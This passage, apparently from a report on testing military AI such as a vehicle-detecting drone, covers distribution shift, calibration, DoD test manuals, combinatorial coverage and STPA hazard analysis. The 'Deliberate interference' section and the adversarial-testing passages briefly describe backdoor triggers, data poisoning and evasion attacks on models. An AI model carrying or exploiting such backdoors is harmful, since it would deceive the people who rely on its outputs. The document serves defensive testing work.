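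Engineers face a related loss when they compress a model for a small computer. They may store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), remove the weights that seem to matter least (pruning) or train a smaller network to imitate the large one. Each method slightly changes the model's detection scores. If the threshold for a detection is 0.50 and compression lowers the scores by 0.04, a truck in clear air that scored 0.93 is still detected at 0.89, but a truck in dust that scored 0.52 falls to 0.48 and is missed. A test on clear images would barely show the loss, because most trucks in them score far above the threshold. Engineers can easily find it before fielding if they run both versions on the same difficult images, but they cannot make this comparison once only the small version is in the field.

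### Faulty updates and data pipelines

Ordinary software crops, rescales and recolours each camera image before it reaches the model. The committee notes that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. A new camera program might sharpen edges more strongly than the old one, or a programming error might swap the red and blue channels. The model would process these images without any error message because they are still grids of numbers in the right format.

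Updating a model also creates risks. Retraining it to work in dust can worsen its detection in snow, and engineers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Vela and colleagues list this and the effort of labelling new data among the reasons why industries such as healthcare have avoided automatic retraining. Some models keep learning in the field, which Kapusta and colleagues describe as drift inside the system. A faulty update reaches every drone in a fleet at about the same time, so one drone cannot serve as a backup for another.

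Engineers can often identify these faults by when they start. If detections fall in every unit on the day of an update, engineers know to check the update, as long as someone has recorded which version each drone carried.

### Deliberate interference

Besides evasion and data poisoning, an opponent can try to tamper with software or communications. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker planted during training. The committee considers it impossible in practice to test for every trigger. Retraining on images from the field gives an opponent another opportunity to attack, because the opponent has some control over what the drone films.

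Interference by an opponent harms security and also makes average robustness a less reliable measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to ordinary damage as an average, weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs, but robustness to an attack as a worst case. A drone that fails in only one condition in a hundred has a good average, but an opponent who discovers that condition will try to create it every time.

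Opinions differ on how much of the research on such attacks applies on the battlefield. The committee found that existing studies assume unrestricted access to the model, which ordinary military protections should make difficult. It also acknowledges that an attack developed on an accessible model may work on a protected one, and that camouflage requires no access at all. It judges that conventional cyber threats often outweigh the new ones, so protecting the model against subtle image changes is no substitute for securing the network that carries its updates. Defences can also reduce performance under normal conditions, and those designed for known attacks do not stop new ones.

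### Use for tasks outside the design

Sometimes the task changes while the system and the environment stay the same. The developers of the reconnaissance drone may have set a low detection threshold because a missed convoy matters more than a few false alarms. If the unit uses the same reports to direct artillery, each false alarm becomes a possible strike on an empty field or a farmer's tractor. The committee likewise notes that surveillance may call for high recall, while targeting may call for high precision at the expense of recall.

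A new task can also involve objects the model has no label for. A model that has to choose between "truck" and "tank" will label a fishing boat as one or the other. The existing test results do not apply to the new task, so the system's reliability for it is unknown rather than low. This cause should be the easiest to foresee, because a commander decides on the new task. But the commander can recognise the problem only if the documentation states which tasks the makers designed and tested the drone for.

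### Silent degradation

Degradation in a drone's detection model can be harder to notice than a crash, because the drone may go on flying, filming and reporting as usual. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation, in which answers keep arriving on time and in the expected format but fewer of them are correct. Shelby writes about banks and offers examples but no measurements. In one example, a credit model scores a new group of customers inaccurately while every indicator on the technicians' dashboard stays green, because the dashboard shows only whether the service is running.

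In the earlier drone example, the model produced 50 reports per 1,000 images in clear daylight but only 25 in dust. The operator would see half as many reports, which could also happen if the road were quieter.

The confidence figure beside each report is an unreliable warning to the operator because of how models compute it. In a typical classifier, the last step converts the scores for the possible labels into positive numbers that add up to one, and engineers treat the largest as the model's confidence. These numbers only compare the labels with one another, so a brown smudge that scores much higher for "no vehicle" than for "vehicle" receives high confidence, even if no training image looked anything like it.

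A system's confidence is well calibrated if it matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure the expected calibration error, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a system gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 45 are correct (75 per cent), the gap is 15 points. If it gives another 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and 22 are correct (55 per cent), the gap is 5 points. The expected calibration error for all 100 answers is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

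In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how this error changes under shift. They applied 16 types of image damage, each at five severities, to test images for networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. They compared the plain networks with several methods for improving confidence figures, including temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles. Temperature scaling divides all scores by a constant that engineers choose using familiar data. Dropout repeats the calculation many times with random parts of the network switched off. The ensemble averages the answers of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the calibration error on damaged ImageNet photographs, in percentage points.

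| Method | Median over all types and severities | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method's calibration worsened as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but lost much of its benefit on shifted ones, as expected, because engineers had chosen its constant using familiar data. Ensembles remained the best calibrated. Networks trained on the same images tend to make similar predictions on familiar images and different predictions on strange ones, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence on the strange images. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computing of one. Five networks provided most of the gain, but a small drone may not have the power to run even that many.

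The results were worse when the correct answer was not among the classes the models had learned. One test used DNA sequences from both bacteria the models had learned to name and bacteria they had not. Even for the best method, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were correct. An ensemble reduces silent degradation, but an operator still cannot take high confidence as proof that the drone is within its operating envelope.

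### An Air Force targeting model in 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the failure of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well under perfect conditions until a subtle change made its performance collapse. It had started with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. Simpson put its accuracy at about 25 per cent and its confidence at 90 per cent. In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021), he called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

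If both figures are averages over the same answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 65 percentage points, about four times the upper quartile for a plain network in the ImageNet tests. An analyst who received 20 reports at 90 per cent confidence would expect 18 to be correct, but only five would be. The Air Force's problem is common in military work, because the armed forces may have many images from one type of sensor or viewpoint and very few from another.

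The case deserves some caution as evidence because it rests on one officer's spoken summary, which gave no number of trials and no definition of accuracy. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which suggests use in the field, but the original article describes a test of an experimental program. The general's account shows that a military model can degrade silently, but not how often fielded models do, and in this instance the test exposed the fault.

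### AI faults and ordinary faults

A drone may fail to detect a truck because of a bad model, a bad cable or a dirty lens, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the drone stores its raw images, engineers can replay them on a laboratory computer using the version of the model that passed the tests, and ask a person to look at the same images.

| Can a person see the truck? | Does the laboratory copy find it? | Where to look first |
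|---|---|---|
| No | No | Camera, camera mount or weather |
| Yes | No | The model and its training data |
| Yes | Yes | Onboard computer, compression, a later update or the radio link |

The categories overlap in practice. If light dirt on a lens causes a model to miss a truck, the problem is mechanical, but a more robust model would have found the truck anyway. The unit may be able to fix the problem by either cleaning the lens or retraining the model.

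Two failures of autonomous boats in US Navy exercises in 2025 show why it matters to distinguish AI failures from ordinary ones. David Jeans of Reuters reported on a test off California in which one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The stall was an ordinary failure that any computer-controlled vessel could suffer. The collision may have happened because a model did not recognise the boat ahead, but a lost command or a faulty steering program could have had the same result. Video of the impact is not enough to identify the cause without the boat's internal records.

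The other case, from May 2025, involved Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) covered the company's setbacks, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post, relays the newspaper's account of a Navy exercise. As the Navy was launching 30 drone boats, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews were towing them to shore until nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors gave warnings and Navy personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

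The description of boats rejecting their inputs and stopping suggests a problem with commands, data formats or settings, rather than a learned model misreading an image. Testers have long experience with such faults. The designers may even have intended the boats to idle when they received bad inputs. If so, that response was safe for a single boat in open water but less safe for a group of boats among other ships.

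## Testing the model and the system: datasets, coverage and stress

If the drone's model misses trucks in dust, testers want to know before a unit relies on it. Until the mid-2020s, American defence testers had few shared rules for finding such failures. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a panel created by Congress, called for "an entirely new type of T&E" (test and evaluation). The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reported that the Air Force still relied largely on ad hoc procedures. Most of its AI projects followed sound commercial practice, but their methods were inconsistent and would not scale.

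Several offices then issued guidance. In May 2024, CDAO (2024) published four frameworks covering the model and its data, the people who work with it, its integration into a larger system, and its performance in operations. DOT&E issued its manual that December, and the developmental test office issued its guidebook in February 2025. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that manuals state the Pentagon's requirements, while guidebooks describe how to meet them. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September.

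### What the manual requires and what it permits

The Department of Defense distinguishes in the manual between what testers "must" do and what they "may" do.

| Subject | Required | Left to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Test the model inside the system, together with its operators | Test the model by itself |
| Data | Keep an independent test dataset from the developers | Enlarge that dataset over time |
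| Adequacy | Define criteria for whether the testing was adequate | Choose the measures |
| Methods | Automate tests as far as possible | Use combinatorial, differential or fuzz testing, which appear only as examples |
| Attacks | Include data poisoning, evasion and other attacks in live-fire tests | Track the model's performance under attack during training |

The manual sets no minimum score or minimum number of tests, so a programme could comply with it while using a weak measure of adequacy. DOT&E can also approve exceptions for the systems it oversees. Anyone who wants to know how well a programme tested its system has to read the criteria the programme chose.

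The manual was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included it without amendment when the newest entry was dated 10 July 2026. The list does not show how many programmes follow the manual.

### Four kinds of data

The Department of Defense divides the data for an AI model into four sets, each with a different purpose.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
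|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers compare versions and adjust settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Both sides check the finished model in the same way | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers estimate performance in operations | Testers only |

Developers need data beyond the validation set because, when they choose the best of many versions, its validation score tends to overstate its performance. Suppose they train 20 versions of the drone's model, each of which would find 85 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and compare them on a validation set of 200 vehicles. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the top scorer will find about 90 per cent of the vehicles on average, although it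 is no better than the rest.

Keeping the final test set secret prevents developers from tuning a model to it, but does not make the test realistic. If the secret set held only daylight images, a good score would show only that the drone's model had not memorised its training images. The manual therefore calls for the independent set to include both familiar cases and new ones (out-of-distribution samples), and to allow for erroneous inputs. Testers should report the results for familiar and unfamiliar cases separately, because a combined score would depend on how many of each they chose to include.

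In the guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a common practice that can defeat this purpose. Developers set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their original data for testing, and may reserve part of it as an independent set. The guidebook also advises them to check that the parts are statistically similar. An independent set made this way is secret, but it closely resembles the training data. To meet the manual's standard, testers also need images from another region, season or camera.

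Training and test data can be too similar even when no image appears in both sets. If engineers shuffle the frames of one video and divide them between training and testing, the model will be tested on the same trucks it was trained on, filmed a fraction of a second earlier or later. They can avoid this by keeping all the frames from a flight in the same set.

Any of the sets may contain synthetic data, such as computer-generated images of trucks in snow. The model may learn a pattern that exists only in the simulator, such as trucks in snow always having sharp edges. If testers use the same simulator for the independent set, the model will pass despite this flaw. The guidebook suggests looking for such flaws with principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which data vary most. If real and synthetic images vary in very different ways, testers should suspect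 the synthetic ones.

The Pentagon also expects someone to verify that data are correct, validate them for the intended mission and accredit them for specific uses. The Pentagon had issued no official guidance on how to do this when the guidebook appeared.

### How far the test data are from the field

A simple way to compare the test set with expected field conditions is to take half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each condition occurs. If 90 per cent of the vehicles in the drone's test set appear in clear air and 10 per cent in dust, but the unit expects 60 and 40 per cent, the result is 30 percentage points. Testers can also adjust overall recall for the expected conditions. With the earlier recall figures of 90 per cent in clear air and 40 per cent in dust, it falls from 85 per cent to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70 per cent. This adjustment works only if recall within each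 condition is the same in the field as in the test.

Frequencies of single conditions do not reveal which conditions occurred together. For this, testers can use combinatorial coverage, for which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give two formulas. For pairs of settings, they are:

coverage = pairs that occur in the data / all possible pairs

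set difference = pairs in the field data that are missing from the training data / all pairs in the field data

For example, light (noon or dusk), air (clear or dust) and ground (farmland or desert) have 12 possible pairs of settings. The training images show farmland in clear air at noon, in clear air at dusk, and in dust at noon, so they cover seven of the 12 pairs, or 58 per cent. The unit then patrols farmland in clear air at noon and in dust at dusk. Images from the patrol contain six pairs, and only dusk with dust is missing from the training data. The set difference is therefore one in six, or 17 per cent. A list of single conditions would not show this gap, because the training data include both dusk and dust, though never together.

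Cody and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and then gave it images rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and where a second network placed it on a map of similar images. An image counted as covered if the training data contained every pair of its factor values.

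| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, not covered | Share of pairs new to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

The measure identified harder images at every angle, so it is useful for building a difficult test. But the network misread 79 per cent of the covered images at 90 degrees. The share of new pairs also did not predict the loss, as it was 7 per cent both at 15 degrees, where the network did well, and at 75 degrees, where it did badly. The correlation Cody and colleagues report is with the reverse measure, the share of pairs from upright images that are missing from the rotated ones.

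Even that correlation disappeared when they left out the fourth factor, because rotation hardly affects the others. No coverage measure is sufficient, mainly because it depends on factors that people chose, and the model may depend on something else. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023), which uses six public datasets, notes earlier evidence that the value of such measures varies greatly between datasets. Testers must also divide continuous quantities such as visibility into levels, and the score depends on how they do so. Before fielding, they may have few field images to compare with their own.

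A Pentagon-sponsored tool called CODEX calculates these measures. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities that does research for the Pentagon, reports in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) that models varied more in performance on test images with uncovered combinations than on images with covered ones. It found a less clear relation between performance and how often a combination occurs in the data.

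### Increasing the stress in steps

Testers can make conditions worse in steps and record when performance becomes unacceptable, rather than compare datasets. For example, they can add simulated dust at several strengths to the same images and plot the model's recall at each strength. The figures below are invented.

| Visibility | Vehicles found out of 200 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 180 | 90% |
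| 1,000 m | 172 | 86% |
| 500 m | 142 | 71% |
| 250 m | 80 | 40% |

If the unit needs a recall of at least 70 per cent, the evidence supports an operating envelope down to 1,000 metres. At 500 metres the drone's measured recall is 71 per cent, but with 200 vehicles the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 77 per cent. Testers should add more vehicles and more steps below 1,000 metres. The Department of Defense wants them to find out whether performance declines smoothly or breaks suddenly at such boundaries, and they cannot rule out a sudden drop between test points with only four points.

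The steps also need to correspond to physical conditions. A commander cannot interpret a software setting of "dust level 3" until testers have flown in real dust, measured the visibility and checked that the model performs about as well as it did on the simulated images.

The same method works for wear. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center built a virtual optical sensor from models of a lens, a camera and an image classifier. Its researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the image, and doubled or halved the resolution, and these hardware changes affected the classifier's performance. They recommend calibrating the testbed against a real sensor, so for now it demonstrates the method but does not give wear limits for any actual camera.

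### Combinatorial testing

Curves for single conditions do not show what happens when several conditions worsen together. Ten factors at two levels each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If testers need to cover only every pair of settings, six well-chosen flights are enough. Ten factors form 45 pairs with four possible combinations of settings each, or 180 in total, and each flight covers 45 of them.

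In the plan below, 0 stands for the first setting of a factor and 1 for the second.

| Factor (0 / 1) | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Flight 4 | Flight 5 | Flight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (noon / dusk) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Air (clear / dust) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ground (farmland / desert) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance (1 km / 3 km) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
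| Wind (calm / gusts) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lens (clean / dirty) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Radio link (strong / weak) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Power (full / saving) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cover (none / nets) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trucks (moving / parked) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each factor is at its second setting on a different set of three flights, chosen from flights 2 to 6. With only five flights to choose from, any two of these sets share at least one flight, and on that flight both factors are at their second setting. Because the sets differ, only one of the two factors is at its second setting on some other flights. Neither is on flight 1.

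The method comes from software testing, where most failures involve only a few parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). A programming error that occurs only with two particular settings usually appears the first time a tester combines them.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. In this plan, the drone never looks for parked trucks in dust at dusk. Any three factors have eight combinations of settings, and six flights can include at most six, so the plan misses at least a quarter of all three-way combinations. It also misses factors that nobody listed and values between the two levels.

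A single trial also proves little about a learned model. If the model finds 40 per cent of trucks in some combination of conditions, it has a 40 per cent chance of finding the one truck that testers place there. By the zero-failure rule, six successful flights would demonstrate only about 76 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence, and only for that mixture of conditions. When a flight fails, the cause is unclear because several conditions were bad at once, so testers need follow-up flights that change one or two of them.

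Testers who use stored images can test a combination of conditions only if they find an image that matches it, and there may be none taken through a dirty lens in desert dust. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center names this as one reason the method does not transfer directly from software. Testers can use the gaps to decide which images to collect next.

### Tests without an answer key

Labelling images takes time, so testers also use methods that find suspicious answers without labels. In differential testing, they run several similar models on the same images and examine those on which the models disagree. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) cites DeepXplore, which applies this idea to neural networks. DeepXplore is also designed to activate as many of a network's internal units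 as possible, much as software testers try to run every line of a program.

Suppose two models each miss 10 per cent of trucks. If their misses are independent, both models miss 1 per cent of trucks and they disagree on 18 per cent. If they were trained on similar images, they might both miss 6 per cent. They would then disagree on only 8 per cent, and differential testing would not find the 6 per cent that both miss. The method is better suited to comparing the drone's full model with its compressed version, where any disagreement shows a change caused by the compression.

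Testers can also compare a model's answers to an original image and an altered copy. If an image of a truck becomes slightly brighter or shifts a little to the left, the model's answer should stay the same. DeepTest, another tool that Seif and colleagues describe, searches for changes in brightness, contrast, scale and rotation that produce difficult cases. Testers must choose changes that leave the correct answer intact, because if they darken an image until nobody can see the truck, a changed answer is not an error.

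### Invalid inputs and deliberate attacks

Fuzz testing feeds a system large numbers of random or unexpected inputs. In negative testing, testers deliberately choose invalid inputs and check how the system handles them. For the drone, they might send half an image, a black frame, a picture with yesterday's time stamp or a latitude above 90 degrees.

Testers must first decide what a correct response is. Ordinary software fails such a test if it crashes, but the drone's model may fail silently by returning a confident "no vehicle". A safe system would reject the frame and alert the operator. Testers also need to test the response at the scale of the mission, as the idling drone boats in the Navy exercise illustrate.

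In adversarial testing, a team attacks the system as an opponent would, trying to make it fail. The Department of Defense requires live-fire tests of AI to cover data poisoning, evasion, interrogation (querying a system to learn about it) and extraction. Security specialists usually use extraction to mean copying a model or recovering its training data through its outputs, but the glossary in the department's manual defines it as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is ordinary data analysis. Testers should therefore state in their plans which attack they mean.

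The results depend on how much the team knows about the model. With white-box access it can inspect the model's weights, while with black-box access it sees only inputs and outputs. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If the attacks fail, there may still be weaknesses that the team could not find with the time and access it had, so reports should state how much of each it was given.

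Sometimes the government has no right to examine or even query the model on its own. In that case, the Department of Defense advises testers to design whole-system tests for failures that machine learning is prone to, such as large reactions to small changes in input, and to consider using simulation to look for the worst cases.

### From stored images to live trials

Testers usually begin with cheap tests that leave out much of reality and move on to expensive ones that include more of it.

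| Stage | What it can show about the drone | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Detection in thousands of images | Timing, hardware and operators |
| Simulation | Thousands of patrols, including dangerous ones | Anything the designers did not simulate |
| Hardware in the loop | The real onboard computer processing simulated video | Real light, dust and vibration |
| Live trial | The whole system in the hands of a unit | Most combinations of conditions |

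Defence testers also classify simulations by whether the people and equipment are real. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, as pilots do in a flight simulator. In a constructive test, software simulates both the people and the equipment. The Department of Defense requires test organisations to combine the three types so that they can explore failures safely. For example, a unit could fly one real drone while software adds 20 simulated ones and an opponent that jams their radio links.

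The Department of Defense guidebook quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation to run thousands of cases in simulation and then use live tests to check that behaviour matches in the extreme ones. This depends on an accurate simulation. The most faithful kind runs the system's actual software in real time, so the government must have bought the rights to use that software. A small timing error, or a missing feature that no human would notice, can change a learned model's output. The guidebook also warns that the methods for cases with few live data in the Pentagon's separate simulation guidebook cannot validate a simulation under conditions where live data are absent and behaviour may change abruptly, which is where testers would most like to use simulation instead of flying.

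Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center spoke to three electronic warfare programmes that use AI to recognise and counter enemy signals. All three had moved or were moving to flight testing, partly because some developers doubted that ground facilities, the intermediate stage, could create a realistic enough environment. Flight tests are more realistic but less rigorous than tests in a good ground facility. Ground facilities are booked all year, and a typical test lasts a few weeks and allows a couple of thousand runs. The researchers recommend adaptive designs, in which testers use early results to choose the next runs and focus on the conditions where errors or variation are greatest.

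The same centre tried to calculate the best sequence of cheap and expensive tests. Its researchers simulated a car's vision system at several levels of realism and tracked their uncertainty about whether it met its requirements. They measured that uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at a probability of 50 per cent and about 0.08 bits at 99 per cent. After each test, their method chose the next one by weighing each option's expected reduction in entropy against its cost.

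| Way of choosing tests | Tests needed to bring entropy below 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Most realistic simulation only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random choice | 12 | 3.07 |

The proposed method needed more tests than using only the most realistic simulation, but took an estimated 63 per cent less computing effort. All the tests were simulations. A defence programme would also have to estimate how often each test that needs little computing agrees with reality, which is hard to do before real-world testing.

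### Pooling evidence from different stages

Seif and colleagues call all the results from a system's development its "body of evidence". Bayesian methods can combine these results. Testers start with an assumption about the success rate and update it with each result. If they first treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, their average estimate after s successes in n patrols is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

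Suppose the drone completes 48 of 50 simulated patrols and 7 of 10 live ones.

| Evidence used | Calculation | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Live patrols only | 8 / 12 | 67% |
| All patrols, counted equally | 56 / 62 | 90% |
| Simulated patrols at one-fifth weight | 17.6 / 22 | 80% |

Counting all patrols equally also makes the estimate look more certain, because its standard deviation falls from 13 to about 4 percentage points. If the simulated patrols were run in clear air and the live ones in dust, the 90 per cent figure applies to neither condition and would badly mislead a commander in a dusty area. The weight of one fifth is only a judgement about how much a simulated patrol should count, yet it moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

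Testers should therefore check whether the results are compatible before pooling them. If the true success rate were 96 per cent, as the simulation suggests, the drone would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of completing seven or fewer of ten live patrols. This is strong evidence that the simulation and the live trial did not test the same thing. A more careful model gives each stage its own success rate and estimates from the data how closely the rates are related, but ten live patrols provide little information about that relation.

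Pooling results is most useful when the conditions are alike and the system has not changed, as in two live trials of the same drone in the same season. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center gave DOT&E web tools for such calculations in August 2024. The tools make the arithmetic easier, but testers still have to decide which results to pool.

### Comparing test results with field performance

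No public trial appears to have compared a military AI system's test results with its later performance in the field. Seif and colleagues compared how well models detect targets in video-game scenes and in footage from a war zone, but both were sources of test data. The National Academies use Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone video, to illustrate the need to retrain models for unexpected and changing conditions. This suggests the original tests did not cover those conditions, but it does not measure how far performance fell.

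In a simple but useful trial, testers would keep one version of the drone's model unchanged, record the recall they expect in each condition, and compare it with the recall during the first months of use. Checking the video in which the model reported nothing would take the most work, because someone has to find the trucks it missed.

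## From mission to hazard: the first half of mission-based risk assessment

Testers can't try every combination of dust, light, terrain and wear, so they have to decide which weaknesses matter most. Engineers have traditionally begun by listing a system's parts, asking how each could fail and working out the effects. An uncrewed vehicle, for example, might drive ahead of a supply convoy and use a model to look for mines in camera images of the road. If the vehicle has 200 parts and each can fail in three ways, the list has 600 entries. Faults can also occur together, which adds 179,700 pairs and almost 36 million groups of three. The list would still leave out low sun, wet clay and mines painted the colour of the road, which can make the model fail even when no part is broken.

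A fault matters only through its effect on the mission. A broken headlamp on the search vehicle hardly affects a convoy at noon but could stop one at night. Attacks that do little harm separately can also be serious together. *Mission Based Risk Assessment (MBRA)*, a briefing by Brunton and Saunders for DOT&E, gives the hypothetical example of an aircraft that faces three attacks at once. A directed-energy weapon, such as a laser, warms a patch of the aircraft's skin without damaging it. A heat-seeking missile is fired but is unlikely to lock on unless the aircraft has an unusually hot spot. A cyber or jamming attack disrupts communication inside the aircraft for at most a second. Analysts who assess the attacks separately rate each risk as low. But the warmed patch gives the missile a hot spot to follow, and the disruption lets it get up to a second closer, which may be enough to destroy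 the aircraft.

Brunton and Saunders call the bottom-up approach "not scalable" for such questions and recommend working down from the mission. In the first half of a mission-based risk assessment (MBRA), analysts derive a list of hazards from the mission and its unacceptable losses. In the second half, they judge how likely the hazards are and choose mitigations and tests.

### Control loops and unsafe commands

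The reasoning in an MBRA comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that has its own chapter in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that older methods work if parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not influence each other through feedback. Its examples include accidents in which these assumptions failed even though no part broke.

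One example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors on the legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, an expected effect that the software requirements omitted. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a Navy pilot aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as instructed, for a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software, as designed, fired a live missile that was better placed.

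STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using rules (the control algorithm) and its picture of the current situation (the process model). For a person, these are procedures and a mental model. In the lander, the process model indicated a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air, so the controller commanded the engines to shut down.

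A command can be unsafe in four ways. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an automatic brake on an airliner.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that the situation requires | The system does not brake after landing |
| The controller gives a command that causes a hazard | The system brakes during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system starts braking too long after touchdown |
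| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each entry includes a context, because braking is safe in some contexts and unsafe in others. Analysts then write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. A learned model fits easily into this scheme. If a camera model misses a mine in dust, it sends wrong feedback to the convoy's controller, and analysts can trace the consequences without having to find a broken part.

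### Comparison with fault trees and failure-mode analysis

STPA is an alternative to two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts, the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. To build a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event, such as a truck hitting a mine, and work down through "and" and "or" branches to the failures that could cause it. A fault tree works from the top down, so the criticism of bottom-up lists applies much more to FMEA.

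The weakness of fault trees is that their branches usually end in separate events, each with its own probability. Suppose the search vehicle's model misses 10 per cent of mines in clear air and 60 per cent in dust, while the convoy commander, who watches the same video, misses 20 and 80 per cent. If half the mines lie on dusty stretches, the model misses 35 per cent overall and the commander 50 per cent. A tree that treats these as independent events multiplies them and predicts that both will miss 17.5 per cent of mines. But even if their misses are independent within each condition, both will miss 2 per cent of mines in clear air and 48 per cent in dust, an average of 25 per cent. An analyst can correct the tree by giving it separate branches for clear air and dust, but only after identifying dust as a factor.

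Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure at all, and took much less time and money. They report that in some cases the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. Such blind trials would be good evidence, but the handbook does not report how many there were, how many scenarios each method found or how many hours each team worked, and refers readers to workshop presentations instead. Leveson and Thomas also developed and teach STPA, so their claim needs independent confirmation. A fair trial would give separate teams the same documents and hours, then compare the scenarios they found with accidents none of them knew about.

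Reports from users also lack a comparison with FMEA. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing by Mutuel from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, reports that an analysis of future helicopters and the systems around them revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases covering several disciplines. The briefing does not say whether FMEA would have found the same gaps.

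Testers can use both methods. Mutuel presents STPA as a supplement to existing analyses, useful for hazards that do not result from failures. The Department of Defense manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), issued on the same day as the manual on AI, lists a "fault tree or equivalent analysis" among the documents that contractors may have to supply for an MBRA. For the search vehicle, a fault tree is well suited to the brakes, whose failures are known and countable, while STPA is better suited to analysing what the commander will do if the model reports nothing.

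### Effort, judgement and gaps

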